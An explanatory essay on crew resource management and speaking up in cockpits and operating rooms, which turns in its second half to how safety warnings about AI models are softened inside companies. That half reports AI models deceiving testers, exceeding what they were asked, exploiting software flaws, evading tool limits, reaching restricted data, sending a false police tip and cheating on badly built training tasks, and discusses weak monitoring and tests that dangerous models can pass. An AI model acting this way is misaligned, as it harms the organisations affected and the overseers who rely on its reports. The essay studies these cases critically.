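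Dennis Fitch, a United pilot who trained DC-10 crews, was aboard as a passenger and offered to help. Haynes brought him to the cockpit, sent him back to look at the wings and then had him work the throttles. That left Haynes and Records free to manage the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, the flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, consulted the airline's maintenance staff, who had no procedure to offer. Haynes asked the others for ideas and used them.

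He also heard a direct refusal when he told Fitch, seconds before touchdown, to close the throttles. Fitch replied that he couldn't or they would "lose it", because engine thrust was turning the airplane. Fitch had no time for a probe or an alert, but he gave a reason for refusing. The airplane broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

In a 1991 talk at a NASA research center, Haynes gave the training much of the credit. Until about 1980, he said, the captain's word had been final, and crews had lost airplanes because of it. The four men in his cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them but had never practiced for such an emergency, so he saw no reason why he should know more about it than the others. If he had not let everyone contribute, he said, "it's a cinch we wouldn't have made it." He also credited luck, including daylight and good weather.

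The NTSB, too, saw the crew's cooperation as a sign of the value of CRM training. After having other DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator, it concluded that a safe landing was practically impossible. The crew's result was therefore remarkable, but the simulator trials don't separate the effect of the training from the crew's flying skill or the luck of having Fitch aboard. It is also unknown how Haynes would have behaved without the course. A captain whose controls have stopped working has good reason to ask for help, and Haynes may already have been a good listener before United trained him.

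We also learn little about doubtful warnings from this flight. Everyone in the cockpit knew within a minute or so that the airplane was in grave danger, so no junior crew member had to persuade the captain of it. Haynes could show what a captain gains by asking for help, but his crew hardly needed graded assertiveness.

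## How well crew resource management has worked

Most pilots like crew resource management (CRM) courses and work together better in evaluations afterward. Nobody has shown directly that the courses prevent accidents, because airline accidents are rare and much else changed as CRM spread. Hospitals borrowed the training from airlines and have tested it in ways airlines could not. In one large hospital system, surgical deaths fell after staff took a CRM course, but a workshop on speaking up had no significant effect in a randomized trial.

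### Liking the course, learning from it and using it

Evaluators of CRM usually follow a framework by the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick that separates four outcomes: whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organization gets the result it wanted, which for an airline means fewer accidents. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. A first officer may enjoy a course on challenging captains and pass a test on it, then say nothing when his captain descends too low.

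In *Team training in the skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned something from them and changed their behavior in the intended direction, but Salas and colleagues concluded that the overall impact of CRM "cannot be truly determined" from such evaluations. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) added 28 newer accounts, including some from medicine and offshore oil, and the results for learning and behavior were more mixed.

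Two later reviews pooled results statistically. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) covered 16 evaluations, and *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) covered 20 from acute medical care. In the table, d is the size of an effect in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

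| Review | Evaluations | Reactions | Learning | Behavior | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues, 2001 | 58 | Positive | Improved | Improved | Unclear |
| *Does crew resource management training work?*, 2006 | 28 | Positive | Mixed | Mixed | Unclear |
| O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | 16 | Positive | Medium effect on knowledge, large on attitudes | Large effect | No pooled estimate |
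| O'Dea and colleagues, 2014 | 20 | 4.25 out of 5 | Knowledge d = 1.05, attitudes d = 0.22 | d = 1.25 | Too little evidence |

An effect of 1.25 is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scored higher than about 89% of untrained people. But "behavior" in these studies covers everything CRM teaches, including briefings and dividing the work, so a crew's score could rise a lot without its first officer becoming more willing to contradict the captain. Crews in a simulator also usually know that someone is assessing their teamwork.

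The gains may not last either. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) quotes FAA guidance that the improved attitudes that follow an introductory course tend to disappear unless the airline keeps reinforcing them.

### What accident rates can't show

Passenger deaths on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures the NTSB cites. This 57% drop came about a decade before the FAA's 1998 deadline for CRM training, but United and some other airlines had started their courses early enough for the training to have contributed. Over the same period, however, airlines were also installing ground-proximity alarms and training pilots in better simulators, and controllers were adopting the radio phrases introduced after Tenerife.

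Pilots' mistakes also contribute to only some accidents. GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by Congress's auditors, examined 169 accidents at the ten major US airlines from 1983 through 1995 and found that pilots' performance had helped to cause about 30% of them. Even a course that eliminated pilot error would therefore not have prevented the other 70% or so, and the effect of a course that only reduced it could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

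In principle, an experiment could isolate the effect of CRM by training a randomly chosen half of all crews and then counting accidents. Suppose the training prevents one accident in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would have to run until the untrained crews had about 350 accidents. All US airlines flying large aircraft had 293 accidents from 1978 through 1990, and only 52 were fatal.

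### Seventy errors that nobody caught

The NTSB's 1994 study began with those 293 accidents. It narrowed them to the 75 that the board had investigated in depth, and then to the 37 in which the board had blamed the crew at least in part. The 37 include United 173 and Air Florida.

The researchers identified 302 errors in these accidents. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge, in which a crew member should have caught a colleague's mistake but did not. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers committed 54 of them and flight engineers six. In 53 cases, the board had named the uncaught mistake as a cause of the accident.

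Some kinds of mistake were much more likely to go unchallenged than others. The table compares the five most relevant kinds, with shares calculated from the study's counts.

| Original mistake | Number | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the airplane's situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Handling the airplane | 46 | 9 | 20% |
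| Procedure | 73 | 11 | 15% |

(These shares are minimums, because the researchers left out cases with too little evidence and sometimes counted one failure to challenge against several similar mistakes.)

A tactical decision error is a bad decision, or a failure to change plans when something signals the need. Crews let more than half of these errors pass, but only 15% of procedural slips. The NTSB explained the difference in a letter to the FAA. A first officer who points out a switch the captain forgot is unarguably right, but one who questions a decision has to be sure it is wrong and may seem to be challenging the captain's authority.

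A captain's failure to act is hard to challenge because there is no particular moment at which to object, so the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain is about to correct the problem. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach. The NTSB's examples of unchallenged errors include continuing to hold and failing to set a time limit for starting the approach, both of which happened at Portland.

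The study can't show how many of the 70 failures involved softened or withheld warnings, because the researchers could not tell whether a crew member had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. Yet they wrote that in one accident, evidently United 173, the first officer had failed to express "his concern" about the remaining fuel in time. That assumes he was concerned, and the transcript doesn't settle whether he was.

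The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take about half the flights each. Among the 15 accidents that the researchers thought least likely to be biased on this point, the captain was flying in 13. If pilots had been alternating, the captain would have been flying in at least 13 of the 15 about 0.4% of the time. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from this pattern.

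Rank is one explanation. When the captain is flying, a subordinate has to object, but when the first officer is flying, the captain can give an order. The NTSB also cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying themselves. A busy captain may therefore make more bad decisions, whatever the first officer says.

### Guam, San Francisco and Kozhikode

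Failures to challenge continued after CRM became common. Robert Sumwalt of the NTSB called inadequate monitoring "The Problem that Never Went Away" in the slides for his talk *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*. But his main statistic was the same 31 of 37 accidents, so the slides add little about the years after 1990. Later accident reports are more informative.

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The captain was descending at night, in rain, without the radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance. The NTSB blamed him for the way he briefed and flew the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer for not monitoring him effectively. About six seconds before impact, the first officer said, "Let's make a missed approach." The engineer also called for a go-around. The captain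 took a few seconds to respond, which was too late to avoid the crash.

The first officer's call was a crew suggestion in Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, and the NTSB regarded it as a direct challenge. But it came late. The captain had been descending below the safe altitudes for the approach for some time before anyone proposed stopping. Malcolm Gladwell interprets the engineer's earlier remark that the weather radar had helped them a lot as a hinted warning that the captain should not rely on seeing the runway. It may have been, but it also makes sense as a remark about the radar.

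Asiana flight 214 is a poor example of an unheeded warning, although it often appears in discussions of Korean cockpits. On July 6, 2013, the Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, and the instructor beside him was in command. Earlier in the approach, a relief first officer behind them called out the high rate of descent, and the pilot flying responded. The airplane's speed then fell more than 30 knots below target. The pilots had not realized that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling speed, and they began a go-around too late.

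Noort and colleagues found that only 1.13% of the crew's speaking turns in the Asiana transcript raised a hazard, the lowest share for any flight of reasonable length on which somebody spoke up. The low share could reflect deference, but a pilot who had not noticed the falling speed would also have given no warning. The NTSB's findings concern monitoring at least as much as communication.

A clearer case of a muted challenge came on August 7, 2020, when an Air India Express Boeing 737 ran off the end of a hilltop runway at Kozhikode, India, in heavy rain. Twenty-one people died. According to the final report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2021), the first officer tried to get the captain's attention with vague, nonstandard remarks as the airplane floated along the runway, then called for a go-around. The captain landed anyway, about halfway down the runway.

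The Indian investigators blamed the captain for continuing and the first officer for not taking over. They attributed the first officer's failure to a lack of assertiveness and a steep authority gradient, and criticized the airline's CRM training. Their criticism of the first officer is fair for the early remarks, but the eventual call was plain and standard, and the captain was required to obey it. Speaking more directly would have helped mainly if it had happened sooner. After the call, the first officer could only have seized the controls of an airplane that was about to touch down, which would have been dangerous.

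When a challenge prevents an accident, no accident report is written, so these accidents don't show that CRM fails in general. If the training works best with captains who are willing to listen, a growing share of the remaining accidents will involve captains who are unwilling to.

The same selection makes trends in accident recordings hard to interpret. In the 172 transcripts that Noort and colleagues studied, the share of turns that raised a hazard fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year and was lower after CRM began, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that captains listen sooner, so crews don't have to repeat warnings, or that CRM prevents the accidents in which speaking up would have helped. Longer recordings might also explain some of the decline, since they would add routine conversation to each transcript.

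The paper also reports that crews responded better to warnings after about 1981, the year it uses for the start of CRM everywhere. This result would be more encouraging, but its printed statistics are again inconsistent. An F-value of 1.685 with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.20, but the paper prints one below 0.001. The statistics for the decline in warnings are consistent.

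Over the same period, the odds that investigators attributed an accident to poor crew interaction rose by 6.5% a year, which would nearly double them in a decade. It seems more likely that investigators learned from CRM to look for the problem, or that better equipment removed other causes, than that crews became worse at working together.

### Surgical deaths in veterans' hospitals

Patients die after surgery far more often than airliners crash, so hospitals can test whether team training saves lives. The largest such study, *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010), used records of 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration.

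Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could attend the course together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. The trainers spent two months preparing each hospital for the course and coached its staff by telephone every quarter for a year afterward. The table compares hospitals that had taken the course with those still waiting for it. The death rates cover deaths within 30 days and are adjusted for how sick the patients were.

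| | Trained (74 hospitals) | Not yet trained (34 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations after | 14 | 14 |
| Reported fall in death rate | 18% | 7% |

The 18% fall at the trained hospitals was statistically significant and the 7% fall at the others was not, but this doesn't by itself show that the two groups differed. A calculation from the printed confidence intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between the two falls.

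The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve, and both groups ended at the same rate. The hospitals were not assigned at random. Regional directors asked for earlier or later training dates depending on how ready their hospitals were, and the readier hospitals may have been about to improve anyway.

Neily and colleagues matched trained hospitals with untrained ones that had been about equally likely to receive the training, given their size, complexity and earlier death rates. Deaths declined about 50% more at the trained hospitals (p = 0.01), and each additional quarter in the program was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. This is good evidence that something in the program helped, though matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Surgical complications fell too, as Young-Xu, Neily and Mills reported in *Association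 between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (2011).

It is much less clear that juniors' challenges to surgeons caused the improvement. The staff's own examples of avoided harm came from the briefings. One team discovered just before surgery that the patient was taking a blood thinner, and others found that they needed an implant or piece of equipment. Fewer than half of the trained hospitals reported better communication, while two-thirds reported greater efficiency. A briefing gives everyone a chance to mention a problem before the surgeon has committed to anything, so a nurse needs less courage to speak up then than to interrupt an operation.

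### Randomized trials of speaking up

The most direct test of assertiveness training is the trial in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016). The participants were 71 qualified anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Half took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and half afterward. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each created a problem that called for a challenge. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three situations.

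The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If 40% of the untrained group spoke up, for example, the researchers could have reliably detected only a rise to about 72% or more. But the result is some evidence against the idea that a single hour of teaching will greatly change how experienced professionals behave.

Afterward, the anesthesiologists often said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. Things that helped them speak included a standard form of words, certainty about the consequences of speaking and a second opinion. Of everything that helped, a second opinion is the best remedy for a doubtful junior because it can settle whether the worry is justified.

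Trainees may be easier to teach. Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anesthesiology residents the two-challenge rule and found that the residents challenged other physicians more in simulated obstetric cases afterward. The study compared the same residents before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from guessing what the second case was meant to test.

Newer trials tend to measure confidence or general skill. OR Manager's *Simulation-based training boosts scrub nurses’ confidence in OR non-technical skills* (2025) describes a trial from Iran in which 60 operating-room staff took either two training sessions or none. The trained group became more confident in their communication and teamwork. Chen and Wang (2026) combined virtual reality with team-based teaching for anesthesiology residents, whose technical and nontechnical skills were still better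 12 months later. This suggests that the learning can last, but a resident can score well on teamwork without having to tell a senior that he is wrong.

Trainees can like a course without learning much from it. The review *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a Swiss trial in which 54 operating-room staff had hygiene training in a simulation and 31 had it by video. The simulation group rated their training much higher (5.15 against 3.67) and said they were more willing to speak up, but neither group improved significantly in knowledge or psychological safety.

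Researchers in the field have become rather pessimistic. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a 2026 study of health workers, observes that it is still hard to persuade people to speak up despite years of training programs and reporting systems. It suggests that hospitals may be wrong to treat speaking up as a routine behavior like hand washing, since a challenge has to change somebody else's mind.

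### The senior's reply

Several experiments have changed the senior's behavior instead of training the juniors. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon later made a mistake in a simulated operation, 82% of the encouraged students challenged it, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. No speaking-up course has shown nearly as large an effect in a randomized trial. However, because the comparison group was actively discouraged, the gain over an ordinary surgeon would probably be smaller.

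A friendlier manner in a senior does not always make juniors more likely to speak up. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had a senior anesthesiologist make wrong decisions in a simulated airway emergency while acting either hierarchically or inclusively. Trainees challenged him about equally in both conditions. Perhaps an explicit invitation to object works better than general pleasantness, or perhaps the trainees were too unsure of the right treatment for his manner to matter.

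Accident recordings offer weaker support for the same idea. Noort and colleagues found that juniors raised fewer hazards in transcripts where warnings got a poor response, but the responses accounted for less than 5% of the variation. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* covers near misses as well as crashes and distinguishes real engagement with a warning from a token reply. By that standard, the Portland captain's "Okay" to "We got about three on the fuel" was a token reply.

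Training juniors can help even if captains don't change, but the gain is limited by how often captains act on warnings. Suppose juniors voice half of the dangers they notice, and captains act on half of those warnings. Crews then deal with 25% of the dangers that juniors notice. If a course gets juniors to voice 80%, the figure rises to 40%. If captains also learn to act on 80% of the warnings, it rises to 64%. Training juniors alone could gain less than 15 points if captains keep ignoring warnings, because juniors may stop voicing them.

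A 2026 study of nurses, *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up behavior*, warns that teaching people how to speak up may not be enough if leaders respond badly. No one has good figures for how often seniors act on warnings in ordinary work. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, note that researchers have mostly studied how to get people to raise concerns and have relied on questionnaires to study how listeners respond. Their tool instead codes what listeners do in recorded conversations. Airlines could apply it to simulator sessions, where they can record a captain's reply to a warning without waiting for an accident.

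## How concerns about AI systems are softened inside organizations

A first officer who notices a danger sits beside the person who can act on it, but a researcher at an AI company who finds something worrying in a test may be several managers away from whoever decides on the release. Outsiders usually learn of the finding from a document the company has edited. Anyone who passes the concern on can weaken it, as Avianca's first officer did when he relayed his captain's order to declare an emergency.

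### Four ways a concern can fail

When someone is worried about a system and the worry changes nothing, one of four things has usually happened:

- Silence: the worried person tells nobody who could act.
- Weak wording: the person raises the concern so tentatively that listeners give it too little weight.
- Weakened summary: the person states the concern adequately, but someone else drops its urgency or its evidence when passing it on.
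- Overruling: the decision-maker hears the concern plainly and decides against it.

Of the four cases, only weak wording and weakened summaries are softening. Someone who stays silent has given no warning to soften, and a manager who overrules a plain warning has understood it. The distinction matters because a course in speaking directly does not help a researcher whose boss understood her and said no. In all four cases somebody was worried, whereas if nobody noticed the danger, the failure was in monitoring.

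Proving that a summary weakened a warning requires both the original message and the summary, and companies rarely publish either. NASA's handling of damage to the space shuttle Columbia is unusually well documented because investigators obtained the engineers' slides and emails, as well as transcripts of the managers' meetings.

### Columbia's foam strike

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In the first volume of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced what happened to the engineers' concerns between those dates.

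The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers asked whether there was a firm requirement for pictures, found none and stopped the effort. The engineers could hardly show that pictures were essential without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have demanded proof that it was safe.

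One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it. The managers had heard his earlier request for the pictures but not how strongly he felt about it.

The engineers then analyzed the damage without pictures. In the title of one slide, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning a margin of safety. At the bottom of the slide, they gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times as large as the 3 cubic inches used in the tests behind that title.

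On January 24 a manager, Don McCormack, summarized the analysis for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He said that the heat-resistant tiles could be significantly damaged and that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but that the analysis did not show heat burning through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, repeated this for people who had not heard him, but left out the uncertainty. She said there was no burn-through, so "no safety of flight kind of issue", only repairs to make before the next launch.

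Nobody had to lie for this to happen. The engineers themselves had concluded, on the evidence they had, that the shuttle could land safely. Ham repeated their conclusion but left out their reason for doubting it. A hedge in a cockpit usually weakens a warning, but at this meeting the hedge was the warning because it qualified a reassurance. Removing it made the shuttle sound safer.

### OpenAI in 2024

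The best-known AI disputes of this kind come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he posted on X that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

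By Leike's account, the leaders knew about the disagreement and did not change course, which would mean they overruled him. But nobody has published what he told them internally, so it is impossible to judge his wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

In the same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then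 published company documents with such provisions and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The agreements encouraged silence mainly among people who had left the company. A researcher who still worked there had not yet signed one, so criticizing a launch in a meeting would not breach it. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

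In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

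Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a different complaint in a podcast that spring. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board was relying on a weakened summary. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the old board's decision to dismiss Altman and found that product safety concerns did not drive it. That finding about the board's motives does not settle whether the information was accurate.

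In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases over safety concerns, and in 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report dangers. AI companies have also begun to disclose their own delays and incidents.

### A shelved model and dismissed flags

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of the model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

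OpenAI acted on this concern by canceling the launch. The case also shows how little outsiders can learn about a company's internal warnings from its public wording. "Didn't quite meet the bar" is a gentle description of a model that deceives people, and an outsider who had seen only that phrase might have guessed that the testers had found something minor.

Anthropic trains Claude partly on practice tasks, which it calls environments, and a badly built task can reward the model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks, and people decided what to do about each one. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been.

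The flags were automated, so wording weakened by deference or tact cannot explain why reviewers overruled them. The reviewers probably did so because they thought the flags were mistaken, not because they accepted the risk. Workload may have contributed, since by spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, and it returned those tasks to use only after fixing them. It says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

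The same post discusses incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic identified two failings in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, so it had not been silent about them. But a document that describes a model as reckless without specifying how securely to contain it resembles a hint in the cockpit. It is not public whether anyone inside the company had also spelled out what to do.

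Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade the limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

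In one case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times in October 2026. "Minimal" may be a fair description of the harm, but the police were objecting to how long it took anyone to tell them. Going by the published facts, this was mainly a failure of detection, and there is no sign that an employee raised the alarm in July and a manager toned it down.

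### What METR agreed with

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

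METR's best guess was that Anthropic's "low" risk rating was right. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave limited capabilities as the main reason, rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Although the reviewers agreed with the rating, they said without mitigation that the evidence did not support much confidence in it.

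METR's other 2026 reviews of Anthropic follow the same pattern. They are the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February risk report, and the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the August one. "Automated R&D" means AI systems doing research and development themselves.

| What METR reviewed | Where it agreed | What it criticized |
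|---|---|---|
| Risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March | Risk was very low | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Automated R&D, February report | Risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate to establish this |
| Misalignment, August report | Risk was low, as a best guess | The report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated R&D, August report | Risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

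An executive, journalist or official who reports only that METR agreed with Anthropic is accurate but omits the information most useful to anyone deciding about the next model. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the reassurance stops applying as the models improve. The same kind of loss occurred at the Columbia meeting, where the conclusion was passed on without the uncertainty. In its November review, METR guards against this by putting the agreement and the warning about the threshold in one sentence, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence passes on both.

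The withheld examples are a more direct case of weakening. Anthropic gave METR an internal version of its August report with examples that were not in the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omissions, but someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured than METR was.

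METR could not repeat the examples, but it could say which conclusion they supported, which restores part of the warning. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing. METR says it changed some wording and a point of methodology, but none of its conclusions.

Anthropic did use its redaction rights the following month, when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers can therefore learn that evidence was removed, but they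 cannot check how METR weighed it.

### Where each case belongs

The table sorts the cases by the outcome that fits best.

| Case | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rocha's unsent email, 2003 | Silence | He had already asked for pictures |
| Columbia managers' meeting, 2003 | Weakened summary | The engineers shared the conclusion |
| Leike's disagreements, 2024 | Overruling | Only his side describes them |
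| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Silence | They applied mainly after people left |
| Toner's complaint, 2024 | Weakened summary | It is an allegation |
| Dismissed flags at Anthropic, 2026 | Overruling | Reviewers probably thought the flags were wrong |
| False tip to the police, 2026 | None, since the problem was late detection | Internal messages are not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None, since OpenAI acted | Internal messages are not public |
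| Examples missing from Anthropic's public report, 2026 | Weakened summary | Confidentiality may justify it |

Linguists studied weak wording in the cockpit, but none of the AI cases is a clear example of it. This may only be because AI companies have nothing like a cockpit voice recorder, so it doesn't show that AI researchers are blunter than first officers. The concerns that become public come mostly from people who resigned, signed letters or published reviews, and these people are less likely than their colleagues to have held back.

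### Why a message might lose force

Without internal records, the effect of ordinary pressures on these companies' safety warnings is a matter of inference. Four seem likely to matter.

Ambiguous evidence can be summarized honestly in more than one way. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. A manager with two minutes of an executive's time will probably pick one interpretation, and the milder one causes less trouble. If the researcher has already hedged, her boss must work out, as a captain does with a junior officer, whether she is unsure or just being deferential.

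The word "low" can also hide a rise in risk or a loss of confidence in the rating. If a company used it for any probability between 0.1% and 5%, the risk could rise fifty-fold without a change of label. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the rating for automated R&D stayed at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because the models had become too good for the company's best tests to measure.

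A calculation shows why the quality of the tests matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. The model passes. If the tests catch 95% of dangerous models, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to

(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) = about 0.3%

If they catch only 40%, it falls to

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95) = about 3%

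A spokesperson could call both risks "low" and say that the tests found no problem, although the second is almost twelve times the first. METR's criticism was largely about which of these situations Anthropic was in.

Warnings become harder to give as a release deadline approaches. A tester who reports a problem three months before a launch is asking for a repair, but a week before the launch she is asking the company to cancel it. She might well describe the problem as something to fix in the next version instead. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week, and that employees had been invited to the launch party before the company knew the results. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that companies do not always keep to a planned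 launch date.

Employees who own company shares have a personal stake in the release schedule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. It also said that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. An employee whose savings are mostly company shares could lose money if her warning delays a model just before the listing. But a dangerous flaw discovered after the listing could cost shareholders more than a delay, so an employee who plans to keep her shares also has a financial reason to speak. No published evidence shows that equity changed what anyone at either company said.

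### Thresholds that turn doubt into action

AI companies have started to set limits that could help a doubtful researcher voice a concern, much as a published fuel minimum would help a first officer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. That designation led the company to expand its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

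The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. They had to show that the wing was badly damaged before anyone would look at it. Under OpenAI's standard, a researcher who says only that she is unsure whether the model is dangerous has already given the company a reason to act.

Such a rule depends on accurate measurement, and no instrument measures misalignment the way a gauge measures fuel. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that deceives its testers in more than 1% of 1,000 trials. A model whose true rate is 1.5% would average 15 deceptions, but about 12% of the time it would produce ten or fewer by chance and pass. If the company tested five slightly different versions with the same true rate, at least one would pass nearly half the time. A sound rule therefore has to limit retesting and count the failures along with the eventual pass.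 The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may be false.

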